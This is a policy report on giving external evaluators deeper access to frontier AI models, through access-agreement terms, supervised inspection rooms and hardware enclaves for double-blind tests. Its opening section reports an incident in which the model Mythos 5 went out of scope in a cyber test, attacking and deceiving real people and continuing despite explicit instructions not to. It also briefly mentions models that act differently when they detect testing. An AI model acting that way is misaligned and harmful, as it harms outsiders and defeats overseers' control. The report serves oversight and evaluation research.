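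The behaviour began on July 25, but UK AISI did not notice it until July 28, when its general security monitoring flagged traffic through Tor, an anonymity network. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. A system for monitoring the agents live might have caught the problem days earlier, but UK AISI did not have one.

UK AISI acknowledged several mistakes of its own. In some runs, a badly configured prompt led the agent to treat the challenge as impossible to solve within the rules. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. UK AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

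UK AISI and Anthropic published separate investigations on October 23. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident for UK AISI with a simulated internet. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With 16 of these edits, Mythos 5 still attacked in every sample, even though, when asked directly, it usually said that an attack would harm a real person.

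The researchers then added a section to the summary that told Mythos 5 not to attack, and it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Such an instruction would normally come from the user or the system prompt, where it might have more effect. Six of the seven models in this experiment frequently attacked in situations where they also acknowledged the harm.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5 went out of scope in nine of its 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. Anthropic also stresses that UK AISI had deliberately enabled internet access, which was then its standard practice but no longer is. Both organisations contributed to the incident, since UK AISI provided the internet access and Anthropic had trained the model that used it to deceive people.

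### Terms that could prevent a repeat

An access agreement should settle several things before anyone runs a dangerous test:

- Internet access: keep it off unless the test needs it, and then allow only listed sites. The parties should reconsider the list for each more capable model. They also need to check for accidental connections, because Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three other incidents in which a misconfiguration at an outside evaluator let Claude models reach the internet.
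- Safeguards: list the filters the developer will switch off and the protection that will replace each one, such as live monitoring that can stop a run. Turning filters off is still necessary for measuring what a model can do. It is also less artificial than it sounds, since iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* notes that Anthropic supplies Mythos 5 to invited users without the filters on its public sibling, Fable 5.
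- Containment: assume that the model may ignore its instructions. The experiment with the explicit warning is good evidence that a rule in the prompt cannot replace a technical barrier.
- Notice: set deadlines for telling the developer, affected people and any website involved. UK AISI told GitHub, the site that hosted the project, before publishing its report, and worked with it to remove what the agent had left behind.
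- Evidence: decide who can read the records. After the incident, UK AISI and Anthropic agreed that a few researchers at each organisation could read the unredacted transcripts, while a larger group saw redacted versions. UK AISI also arranged to share the transcripts with METR for an independent review.
- Responsibility for harm: decide who compensates outsiders. A sensible default would make the party that controls the network pay first. It could then recover some of the money if the developer had known about a dangerous tendency and not disclosed it. The victim would not have to wait while the two argued over whether the network or the model was at fault.

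Tighter controls may make a model look less capable than it would be in an attacker's hands, for example because it cannot download tools. UK AISI also lost testing time because it paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute was ready to resume most of its testing only around October 1, after it had restricted internet access, added live monitoring and changed how it designs tests. UK AISI therefore could not have run some of its most sensitive tests anyway when the White House made its request in September.

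### Institutes in other countries

Cavanaugh and Camilleri count ten other countries that have set up similar institutes. Apart from CAISI, these institutes appear to have much less access to unreleased models. Australia was still establishing its institute in May 2026, when it agreed to exchange testing methods with Britain, according to the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026). Singapore ran a pilot with hardware enclaves in 2026, as UK AISI had done in 2024. Smaller institutes may get more from sharing UK AISI's methods and results than from negotiating separately with every developer.

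### UK AISI's access on the five questions

- Depth: strong for a voluntary arrangement. UK AISI has had models with filters off, full written reasoning and at least one pre-release snapshot, but there is no documented case of it inspecting the internals of a closed model.
- Time: uncertain. The memoranda set no minimum, and the dispute with the White House showed that another government can delay the start.
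- Information: good on some safeguards and monitoring systems, weaker on training. Järviniemi and colleagues left open whether Anthropic's training methods explained Mythos 5's inconsistency, because answering that would require detailed information about the training process.
- Freedom to report: good in practice. UK AISI published its critical finding about GPT-6 Astra on September 28, in the middle of the dispute over access. The memoranda do not guarantee that freedom.
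- Effect: real but hard to measure. Its tests have exposed dozens of vulnerabilities, and Anthropic has redesigned safeguards in response to government testing. UK AISI cannot delay a launch, and there is no public count of how often a developer has postponed one because of its findings.

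## Inspection in supervised rooms and research data centres

A developer that refuses to send its weights or training data to an evaluator can let the evaluator examine them in a room the developer trusts. Courts, statistical agencies and telecoms regulators have used this method for years. The examiner works on a computer that someone else controls, usually without a phone or an internet connection, and someone checks any notes or results before the examiner can take them away. Hardware enclaves aim for similar protection without a human supervisor, but a supervised room needs no new technology.

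### The Huawei centre in Banbury

British phone networks used a lot of equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, and the government considered this a security risk. Under an agreement between the two, the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010. Its staff read Huawei's source code, the text that programmers write, and tested the products for flaws. Huawei owned the centre and paid the staff, but the government had most of the control. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021) sets out the rules:

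- Staff needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services. It typically took six months, and new recruits worked under escort until they had it.
- The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) decided which products to examine and led the appointment of senior staff.
- The head of the NCSC chaired the oversight board, with a Huawei executive as deputy. If the members disagreed, the chair's side had the final say.
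- The accounting firm Ernst & Young checked every year whether Huawei's headquarters had interfered. The government paid for this audit.
- Board members had to keep company information confidential, but this duty did not override the board's duty to report to the government.

Huawei had its own security requirements. According to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* (2019), both the government's security teams and Huawei's headquarters approved the building, and Huawei was satisfied that the building could hold all of its source code.

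In 2018 the centre had 38 staff and completed 39 product evaluations. It reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to British phone companies. The software for one 4G base station contained 70 full copies of OpenSSL, a common encryption library, in four versions. A later release had only six full copies but still appeared to contain code with ten publicly known flaws, some dating back to 2006. The NCSC blamed poor engineering and did not believe the Chinese state had planted the defects.

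The centre also could not confirm that the code it read was the code running in British networks. To check, it had to build the software from source and compare the result with what Huawei shipped, but Huawei's build process was too disorderly for this to work at scale. By the end of 2020, ten years after the centre opened, Huawei had provided matching source code for only eight product builds. An AI evaluator would have the same problem if a developer showed it one set of weights and served customers another.

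Because of these problems, the HCSEC Oversight Board could offer only "limited assurance" about the equipment. Huawei promised to spend $2 billion over five years on better engineering, but the NCSC found its plan for repairing the base station unacceptable. Inspection was much better at getting individual flaws fixed than at changing how the company worked. In 2020 Huawei fixed every vulnerability the centre reported, but the board saw no overall improvement in the quality of Huawei's engineering.

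The auditors were satisfied with the centre's independence but found some weak points. Hardware arrived late for six of the centre's nine requests in 2020, and earlier audits had found similar delays. The board did not think the delays had affected the centre's work. It was more worried about a contractual matter that had restricted which products the NCSC could choose to examine that year.

American sanctions disrupted the inspections more than Huawei's delays did. In May 2020 the United States tightened its export rules, and the NCSC concluded that Huawei could no longer send affected products or designs to the centre while Huawei's British subsidiary owned it. Huawei moved the centre into a separate company that November, but the NCSC also doubted that anyone could vouch for equipment that Huawei would have to redesign without American technology. The UK government's *Huawei legal notices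 issued* (2022) announced an order to 35 network operators to remove Huawei from their 5G networks by the end of 2027, and cited the effect of the sanctions. As in the 2026 dispute over UK AISI's access to new models, a foreign government was able to disrupt an inspection that both parties had agreed to.

Huawei defended the centre even after critical reports. ITPro's *Huawei kit contained flaws of 'national significance', NCSC reports* quotes a spokesperson calling for equally strict reviews of all vendors. The same demand is reasonable for AI, because inspecting one developer reveals little about its rivals.

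### Training data in the New York Times case

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, alleging that they had copied millions of its articles to train AI models. To prove this, the newspaper's lawyers had to search training data that the companies kept secret. In such cases, American judges issue protective orders, which make a party show its secrets to the other side but restrict who may see them and for what purpose.

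The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order re* (2025) gives detailed terms for inspecting data that Microsoft held. The data came from post-training, the stage that refines a model after its main training. Microsoft and the publishers agreed on these terms, and the judge approved them:

- Each lawyer or expert signs an NDA. Microsoft gets the person's name five business days before the first visit, checks photo identification and keeps a log of arrivals and departures.
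- The visitors use a secured laptop during business hours. With notice, Microsoft has to make a reasonable effort to let automated searches run around the clock.
- They can ask for their own software on the laptop, normally seven days ahead, and Microsoft may not unreasonably refuse.
- They can't bring in phones, cameras or drives. They can take notes on a separate computer, including statistics such as the number of matches, but can't copy the data.
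- Microsoft may watch from outside the room, only to prevent copying. It must also provide an unmonitored room nearby with internet access.
- If the visitors need an extract for court, Microsoft has seven business days to supply it or object. If the two sides can't agree, the judge decides.

Most of these terms would suit an AI safety test. An evaluator could record a model's scores without taking its weights, and the developer couldn't use security as an excuse to watch how the evaluator worked. The software rule is less suitable because an evaluator would have to show the developer its testing tools a week in advance. A neutral technician could install the tools instead.

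An earlier arrangement for inspecting OpenAI's own data went badly. In September 2024 OpenAI proposed a "sandbox", a single room in San Francisco where the publishers' lawyers could search its training data on OpenAI's laptops. The judge ordered it, although neither of the law firms representing the Times and the Daily News group had an office in the city. That November, OpenAI's engineers accidentally erased evidence that the lawyers had gathered, according to The Verge's *OpenAI accidentally erases potential evidence in training data lawsuit* (2024). The lawyers had spent over 150 hours searching the data.

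In July 2026 the News Plaintiffs (2026), as the Times and the other publishers call themselves, asked the court to punish OpenAI, alleging that the sandbox was unnecessary. OpenAI had told the judge that it had no efficient way to search the training data, but according to the publishers, its witness admitted in April 2026 that the company could do so and had already searched for their content. By their count, the dispute over these searches and ChatGPT's output records took at least 14 motions and 11 hearings. They want OpenAI to pay for their lawyers' and experts' time in the sandbox.

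This is one side's account, and the public version of the motion leaves out key parts of the testimony. Whether or not OpenAI did anything wrong, the publishers depended on the company they were suing for the room, the laptops, the storage and the information about what was searchable. An evaluator in that position should insist on backups that the developer can't erase and get a signed statement of the searches and tests the developer has already run.

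The publishers did have a judge who could compel OpenAI to produce more evidence. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March 2026 she ordered the company to hand over 88 million records of ChatGPT's output. The order came more than two years after the Times sued, a delay that would be far too long for a test before a model's release.

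### Confidential records at the Census Bureau

The US Census Bureau and its partner institutions run Federal Statistical Research Data Centers, where outside researchers can study confidential records about people and businesses. According to the bureau's *Restricted-Use Data Application Process*, researchers need an approved project and "Special Sworn Status", which requires a background check, fingerprints and an oath of confidentiality. The oath lasts for life, and breaking it is punishable by up to five years in prison.

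Research data centres review all material before it leaves. The US Census Bureau's *FSRDC Disclosure Avoidance Review Procedures* (2024) applies this requirement to statistics, programs, written summaries and even notes. Researchers also may not discuss confidential information outside the centre, even with approved members of their own team. An AI developer could adopt the same ban on discussion to reduce the risk that an evaluator casually reveals a memorised training method.

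Economists have used the centres for decades to study individual firms and factories, which would be impossible with published averages. The system works partly because the Census Bureau's reviewers usually have no stake in the findings. They have no reason, for example, to suppress a study that finds American factories inefficient. An AI developer that reviewed an evaluator's notes would be checking findings about itself, so an AI version would need an independent reviewer.

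The Congressional Research Service's *Census Bureau Data* explains that census confidentiality also applies in lawsuits, where nobody may use a business's census reports as evidence without its consent. A similar rule might encourage AI developers to open their records, but it could also make it harder for people harmed by a model to prove their case. Protecting only the evaluator's copy, and not the developer's original records, would limit that problem.

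The centres also have disadvantages. Researchers must pass the application and background check before they can start, and by law their projects must benefit the Census Bureau's own programmes. That requirement makes sense for a statistical agency, but a developer should not be able to reject a safety test because it does not benefit the company.

### Platform data under the EU's Digital Services Act

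Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to give approved researchers access to internal data. Researchers have been able to apply since October 29, 2025, according to *Enhanced access to platform data under new rules* (2026), a guide by the law firm RPC. They must be studying "systemic risks", such as illegal content or harm to children, or how well platforms reduce those risks. Article 40 does not cover AI models as such, but the European Commission has separate powers over them under the EU AI Act.

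National regulators, called Digital Services Coordinators, decide who qualifies. *The European Commission has adopted a delegated act on access to data* (2025), a notice from the Polish regulator UKE, lists membership of an independent scientific institution and a lack of commercial ties among the criteria. These criteria would exclude many private AI evaluators. Researchers may request only the data they need, and the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, tells them in *Vetted Researcher Data Access* to check first whether public data would be enough. They must also publish their results free of charge.

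A platform that receives a request has 15 days to object that access would expose trade secrets or weaken its security. If it objects, it must propose another way to provide the data, and the regulator decides. The regulator can also require researchers to work in a secure computing environment instead of receiving a copy. AI safety testing could use the same rule, which would protect real secrets without letting a developer refuse access just by calling something a trade secret.

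The system has been slow to start. Regulators and researchers tested the procedure in a pilot before the system began, according to the European Commission's *Commission adopts delegated act on data access under the Digital Services Act* (2025). Yet the Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) describes a meeting with platforms on May 19, 2026, nearly seven months after the start date, to help launch the first data requests. It is therefore too early to judge what researchers will learn or whether platforms will change anything in response, but the delay suggests that a new legal right may not produce access quickly.

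### Who controls the room

All four arrangements vet the examiners, limit what they may study, supervise their work and restrict what they can take away. They differ in who makes these decisions:

| Decision | Huawei centre | Microsoft's data in the Times case | Census Bureau centres | Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may enter | British government | The court's rules, with identity checks by Microsoft | Census Bureau | National regulator |
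| What they may examine | NCSC | The parties, or the judge if they disagree | Census Bureau and any other agency that supplied the data | National regulator |
| Who provides the computers | The centre, with Huawei's money | Microsoft | Census Bureau and its partners | Depends on the regulator's terms |
| Who approves what leaves | Oversight board, for its public reports | Microsoft, then the judge | Census Bureau | Depends on the regulator's terms |

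Delay is the most common failure. Huawei delivered equipment late, the first requests under the Digital Services Act took months to launch, and security clearance can take half a year. Vetting evaluators before a developer has a model ready would avoid some of this delay. Supervised inspection is also expensive, because skilled people must travel to a particular room and others must watch them.

How much the inspected company controls the work seems to matter more than who pays for it. Huawei paid for the Banbury centre, yet the centre's findings were severe and the oversight board published them. In the San Francisco sandbox, the publishers paid for their own lawyers but had to rely on OpenAI for almost everything else. The comparison is imperfect because Huawei wanted to keep its British customers, while OpenAI was defending a lawsuit. Still, evaluators should probably worry more about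 letting a developer choose the evidence than about accepting its money.

### On-site access at AI developers

Frontier developers have let evaluators into their offices, but none has publicly offered a supervised room where outsiders can inspect the weights of its closed models. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) mentions that OpenAI hosted METR's investigators after the attack on Hugging Face and that an outside tester spent three weeks embedded at Anthropic. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw reasoning. This is more access than customers get, but it is not white-box access.

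The visit to OpenAI had some of the same weaknesses as the sandbox. OpenAI's cybersecurity filters interfered with the model METR used to analyse the transcripts, until OpenAI provided a version without them. OpenAI also raised the limit on how much text the investigators could process, from 40 million tokens (pieces of words) a minute to 400 million. Both changes helped, but OpenAI could have refused to make them. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the investigators saw no sign of redactions, but they couldn't search the company's systems to check.

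At a 2018 meeting in Shanghai, Huawei told British officials how it managed software components. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre then checked this account by picking one component, OpenSSL, and having engineers query Huawei's live development database while the officials were there. The results showed that Huawei allowed its products to use far too many versions of OpenSSL, including some with known flaws. An AI evaluator could similarly choose a few records during a visit and watch the developer's staff retrieve them, which would make it harder for the developer to prepare a misleading selection.

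METR wants to go further. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that it wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved in serious incidents and analyse their training data. The existing arrangements compare as follows:

| Question | Huawei centre | Times inspections | Visits to AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | Source code and finished products | Training data, with restrictions on tools and copying | Transcripts, reasoning and some internal models, but no documented inspection of weights |
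| Time | Permanent staff | Repeated visits over a long lawsuit | Six days at OpenAI, three weeks at Anthropic |
| Information | Good, despite late deliveries | Disputed | Staff can explain the records, but the developer supplies them |
| Freedom to report | Strong | Limited to the lawsuit, with confidential material kept from the public | OpenAI could redact non-public information |
| Effect | Individual flaws fixed, little change in engineering | A judge can compel more evidence | Mostly up to the developer |

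A developer could offer a better version now by putting a copy of a model on an isolated part of its own computing cluster and letting vetted evaluators examine the model's internals from a supervised room. The evaluators would choose the tests, and an independent reviewer would remove trade secrets from their notes. An evaluator could still remember a valuable detail, but would have no way to leave with the weights.

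## Hardware enclaves that hide the model from the tester and the test from the developer

A supervised room protects the developer's weights, but the evaluator usually has to run its tests on the developer's machines, where the developer could read the questions. An enclave can protect both. It is part of a processor that encrypts whatever it is working on, so that even the machine's owner cannot read it. The developer puts its model in the enclave, the evaluator adds its questions, and the test runs without either side seeing what the other put in. Google and several partners first did this with a commercial model in 2026.

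### The case for protecting both sides

*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that research on deeper access has focused on the developer's security and neglected the evaluator's. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) points out that a developer that knows the test questions could train its model to behave safely only on those questions, or to hide an ability.

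Test questions also leak by accident. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), the technical report on the 2026 tests, cites a study that found strong evidence of leaked test questions in the training data of about half of the 31 models it examined.

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), Google DeepMind's announcement of the tests, says that contracts and promises not to store questions "have long kept external test prompts confidential". These protections may well be enough for a routine set of questions about hate speech. An enclave is more valuable for classified questions, or for questions that took experts months to write and that the evaluator wants to reuse on the next model.

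### How the hardware proves what it is running

The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip and publishes certificates that let anyone verify the chip's signature. Whenever an enclave starts, the chip creates a new key and encrypts the enclave's memory with it. The key disappears when the enclave stops, and the cloud company that owns the machine never has it.

Encryption is not enough, because the program inside the enclave could simply send the secrets to someone. Each side therefore needs to know exactly which program is running, and attestation provides this information:

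1. As each layer of software loads, the layer below it computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the code.
2. The chip signs the list of hashes. It includes a random number supplied by the person checking, so nobody can pass off an old list as a new one.
3. That person compares the hashes with those of the software they expected, and sends nothing unless every hash matches.

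A hash is useful only to someone who knows which code it identifies. Ideally, the software is open source and its build is reproducible, meaning that anyone who builds it from source gets an identical program and therefore the same hash.

Trask and colleagues illustrate the method with an old puzzle about two millionaires who want to know who is richer without revealing their bank balances. The millionaires write a short program that reads two numbers, outputs who has more and deletes everything. Both check that the enclave is running that program, then send in their balances.

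An AI test is harder to arrange because the code may be secret too. The developer may not want to show how it runs its model, and the evaluator may not want to show how it grades the answers. PySyft, open-source software from the nonprofit OpenMined, partly solves this problem. Each side can black out sections of its code if an automatic check confirms that those sections use only functions from an agreed list. These functions do calculations inside the enclave, such as adding two arrays of numbers, and can't send data out.

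### Running a test

With PySyft, a test goes as follows:

1. The developer prepares the weights and the code that runs the model. The evaluator prepares its questions and grading code.
2. One of them starts an enclave on a cloud service and pays for it. The host can switch the enclave off but has no other special power over it.
3. Both sides get the enclave's attestation and check it separately.
4. If their programs have to fit together closely, they can exchange mock versions, such as a fake model that accepts the same inputs as the real one.
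5. Each side sends its code and secrets to the enclave over an encrypted connection.
6. Each side reviews the other's code, apart from the permitted redactions, and approves or rejects it.
7. If both approve, the enclave runs the test and sends the results to whichever side they agreed should have them. The host then shuts it down.

### What each side still has to trust

| Whom or what | Why trust is necessary |
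|---|---|
| The chip maker | Anyone who stole its signing keys could forge an attestation, and outsiders can't inspect the chip's lowest-level software |
| The cloud operator | It has physical possession of the machine |
| The approved code | Attestation identifies the code but does not show that the code is free of flaws |
| The developer's choice of model | The developer could upload a different version from the one customers use |

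Trask and colleagues argue that the cloud operator and the chip maker would have to collude to break the enclave's protection. However, *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI of a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, warns that enclaves typically offer limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks. It recommends enclosures that prevent tampering or at least record it.

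It therefore matters whose building the machine is in. A developer would feel safest with the enclave in its own data centre, but the evaluator's questions are most exposed there. If the enclave is in another company's data centre, the developer has to send its weights to that company. For most safety tests this is a tolerable risk, but a government with classified questions might want to own the machine.

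Attestation can record a hash of the weights under test, but the evaluator also needs evidence that customers get the same weights. British inspectors had this problem with Huawei, whose source code they could rarely match to the software in British networks. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, proving which version of a model is running seems feasible with current methods, and Anthropic has publicly committed to building a prototype. Such proof would also help developers detect tampering by an employee or intruder.

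### The 2024 trial with GPT-2

OpenMined tried the method in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and UK AISI. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the trial, which used no secret material. GPT-2, an old and freely available model, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset, stood in for UK AISI's questions. The enclave ran on Microsoft's cloud with an Nvidia H100, an AI chip.

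*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) notes that each side could approve or refuse every computation. With everyone on one call, writing, approving and running the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that time. The participants found that the process exposed them to a lot of technical detail, and they wanted something as simple as the padlock that browsers show for a secure website.

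The trial is good evidence that a company and a government body can agree on a computation this way, but weak evidence about security, since nobody had a reason to attack the enclave. The researcher running the test could also see the model's full architecture, which a developer would normally want to hide.

### The 2026 tests of Gemini

The tests that Google DeepMind announced on August 27, 2026 used real secrets on both sides. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and two evaluators tested it:

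- The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit where Brundage works, used questions from AILuminate, a safety test by the industry consortium MLCommons. The questions came from a reserve that no model had ever processed. They covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime.
- Singapore's AI safety institute used its own unreleased questions, which tried to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore.

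Google loaded the weights into an enclave on its own cloud, again with an H100. AVERI encrypted its questions, decrypted the answers and had its staff grade them. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the weights, and Google could not see the questions or the answers.

Flash-Lite was one of Google's smaller models, though Google and its partners call it "frontier class", and customers had been using it since 2025. Google therefore risked much less than it would have with the weights of an unreleased flagship. The tests also came too late to affect the model's launch.

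Trask and colleagues disclose several compromises. AVERI knowingly accepted that it could not inspect all of Google's code or confirm that the code used only permitted functions, because running the model with only open-source components would have taken too much engineering. The enclave's operating system is open source and Google publishes the expected hashes, but outsiders could not build an identical copy because each build uses private signing keys. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation.

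Google was the developer, the cloud operator and the verifier of the attestation. The arrangement still protected AVERI's questions much better than Google's ordinary service, which would have received them as plain text. It protected them well against an accidental leak into training data, but less well against a deliberate attempt by Google to read them. Nothing suggests that Google made such an attempt. A later test could reduce the need to trust Google by using another company's cloud or an independent verifier.

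### What the tests cost and found

Trask and colleagues give no scores, staff hours or total cost, so readers can't tell from their report whether Gemini did well or whether Google changed anything afterwards. They identify legal agreements, code review and coordination between the organisations as the main bottleneck. They write that the enclave itself slows the computation by less than 5%, a figure that comes from Nvidia's engineers, not from a measurement during the tests.

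An evaluator planning a similar test should therefore budget mainly for lawyers and engineers. Later tests could plausibly cost less if the parties can reuse the code and contracts, but this is unproven, and the main public accounts come from organisations that took part and want the method to spread.

In March 2026, the US government's CAISI signed a CRADA with OpenMined to study evaluations in which the data, model or test questions must stay confidential. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) gives national security as one possible reason for confidentiality and says the research is expected to inform voluntary standards. The agreement is between CAISI and OpenMined, so it does not commit any developer to supply a model.

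### Attestable Audits

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that would also let customers check the result. The evaluator agrees on the test with a regulator, so the developer doesn't have to see or approve the test code. The enclave runs the test and publishes a signed record that ties the score to the hashes of the model and the test. When a customer later uses the model, a second enclave confirms that the model's hash matches the one in the record and attaches proof of this to each answer.

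This would prevent a developer from submitting one model for testing and selling another. But the developer would have to serve its customers from enclaves too, and a regulator would have to be willing to review the test.

The researchers built a prototype on Amazon's cloud with Llama 3.1, a small open model from Meta. They gave it 500 questions from each of three public tests. The enclave technology they chose could not use a graphics chip (GPU), which AI models normally run on, so they compressed the model to run on an ordinary processor.

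| Measure | Enclave | Same number of processor cores, no enclave | GPU, no enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Accuracy on a general-knowledge test | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

The enclave cost 2.2 times as much as the same number of processor cores without an enclave, and about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper's introduction says the enclave cost 21.7 times as much as a GPU, but that figure matches the processor without an enclave. At these rates, a test that produces a million tokens would take more than six days and cost $58 in the enclave, compared with less than an hour and a half and $1.20 on the GPU.

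Most of that gap comes from the missing GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expect overhead as low as fivefold with a GPU enclave, and the Gemini tests have since used one. The lower accuracy is a more lasting concern, because if a model has to be compressed to fit into an enclave, the score applies to the compressed model, which may be less capable than the one customers get.

They also suggest running the same audit on chips from several manufacturers, so that people can choose which attestation to believe. This makes the score more credible, but a flaw in any one of the chips could then expose the secrets.

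### Letting evaluators look inside the model

Attestable Audits and the Gemini tests both give the evaluator black-box access. Some evaluators want more access. Apollo Research (2026), for example, wants white-box access to deal with models that behave differently when they recognise a test.

*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a paper for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, proposes "de facto glass-box" evaluation. The model stays in an enclave, and the evaluator studies it through a standard interface that reveals signals from inside the network but not the weights. A separate system controls what leaves the enclave to limit how much of the model anyone could reconstruct.

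Limiting how much data an enclave releases can protect a model's weights very well. If the weights take up a terabyte and the enclave releases at most one megabyte a day, an evaluator who used the whole allowance to smuggle them out would need a million days, or more than 2,700 years. The developer's methods are harder to protect because a few sentences could describe a valuable trick in the model's design, so the developer would still need an NDA to cover them.

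According to the ICML paper, the underlying enclave technology is ready for production, but someone still has to build and test the interface. Casper and colleagues had identified a flexible, secure interface as an unsolved problem two years earlier, and this hardest part of the design still has not been built.

Sources also disagree about whether the technology is ready for the largest models. The Linux Foundation, which hosts the industry group that promotes the technology, says in *Confidential Computing Summit 2026* (2026) that companies are already building protection for frontier-scale models on it. *AViD Workshop 2026* reports that current versions are typically unsuitable for running the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes. The H100 in the Gemini tests has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a one-terabyte model would need at least 13 of them. Connecting many chips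 creates new ways for information to leak, because the timing of messages between them may reveal something about the model. A developer may be able to protect a large model in normal use well before it can offer the same model for a double-blind test.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests using such hardware to prove that a developer ran certain automated tests at regular intervals during training. Evaluators would then have evidence from before the model is finished, when the developer may already be using it internally.

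### An auditor in a box

Some safety questions are about the developer's conduct, so evaluators cannot answer them by testing the model. Suppose a developer promises not to train its model on the model's own written reasoning. An evaluator could check the training records, but they contain trade secrets. In an "auditor in a box", which exists as a working prototype, a language model inside an enclave reads the records instead. The developer and evaluator agree beforehand on the records, the questions and the form of the answer, which might be a single yes or no each week.

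The enclave can prove that the auditing model read what it received, but not that the developer supplied everything, including any incriminating records. Connecting the enclave directly to the developer's systems would help, as would having a human evaluator periodically check that the connection was still genuine.

The developer might also try to fool the auditing model. Both sides need to examine that model, so its weights are public, and the developer can practise on its own copy until it finds text that produces the wrong answer. The model can also make mistakes without being fooled. If it raises a false alarm, the developer could submit more evidence to the box. A public log of every appeal would show repeated attempts to get a better answer.

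For now, enclave testing seems most useful for narrow, repeated questions that a person has already investigated once, because a yes-or-no answer is unlikely to reveal a problem that nobody thought to ask about.

### Whether enclaves resolve the conflict

Isaac and colleagues write that double-blind tests "eliminate this compromise" between exposing the questions and exposing the weights. This is largely right for a fixed list of questions and a model that fits in the enclave, as long as the chip and the code can be trusted. But the conflict over secrets is only one reason evaluators lack access.

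An enclave's most important contribution may be that it weakens the excuse that a test would expose trade secrets. A developer can still refuse to take part because it is short of staff or fears a bad result. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a gap between the secure auditing infrastructure that is possible and what is in use. Getting from the trial with GPT-2 to a test of one small commercial model took about two years.

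Fixed questions are also a shallow way to study modern models, which work as agents that use tools over long tasks. OpenAI describes treating models like chatbots as an earlier approach to evaluation. To test an agent in an enclave, the evaluator would have to put the agent's simulated computers in the enclave too, since an open internet connection would defeat the isolation.

Open-ended work is slower if both sides have to approve every change. In the 2024 trial, everything except the transfer and the run took almost 27 minutes. At that rate, ten follow-up experiments would need about four and a half hours of joint meetings. For conversations with a model, the parties can easily avoid this by approving a general chat interface once and letting the evaluator type whatever it likes. The first tests were therefore shallow more because of how the participants designed them than because of the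 hardware. New analyses of the model's internals would still need some review, because each might reveal something different.

Hiding the test from the developer also has drawbacks. A developer that can't see the questions or answers can't challenge a wrong grade or reproduce a failure to fix it. It also can't notice if someone steals the evaluator's password and asks a helpful-only model for weapons advice, so the evaluator would have to monitor for that itself.

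Trask and colleagues speculate that an enclave might help contain a dangerous model. If the model altered its test environment, the hash would no longer match and the enclave would halt. But the system they describe computes the hashes as the software loads, so it might miss a change the model made later. Until someone demonstrates this protection, an evaluator should not count on it to contain a model skilled at hacking.

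### What the contract still has to settle

An enclave enforces rules about data, which leaves several matters to the contract:

- Version: the developer should identify the weights by their hash, say whether customers will get the same ones, and disclose any later change. It should also say which filters are missing, because a product's filters may run as separate programs outside the enclave.
- Hosting: the parties choose the cloud, the verifier and who pays. The host should have to give a reason for switching off the enclave, and restart an interrupted test.
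- Approval: each side needs a deadline for reviewing the other's code, perhaps five business days, and a list of acceptable reasons for rejecting it. Otherwise a developer could block a test by never approving it.
- Publication: hiding the answers from the developer does not give the evaluator the right to publish them. A contract could still let the developer veto the report.
- Repairs: the evaluator could show the developer a sample of the questions the model failed, then retire them from the test. A neutral expert could settle disputes over grades without showing the developer the rest.
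- Security: each side should promptly report any flaw it learns of in the chip or the software. The contract should also cap the number of questions, to guard against distillation.

The parties still need an NDA because their staff will learn things outside the enclave, for example while reviewing code or discussing how to connect the two programs.

### Enclaves and the five questions

| Question | The Gemini tests | What would improve it |
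|---|---|---|
| Depth | Black-box, with prepared questions | A secure interface to the model's internals, which nobody has yet validated |
| Time | No published duration; the preparation was the bottleneck | Standard contracts and code approved before a new model is ready |
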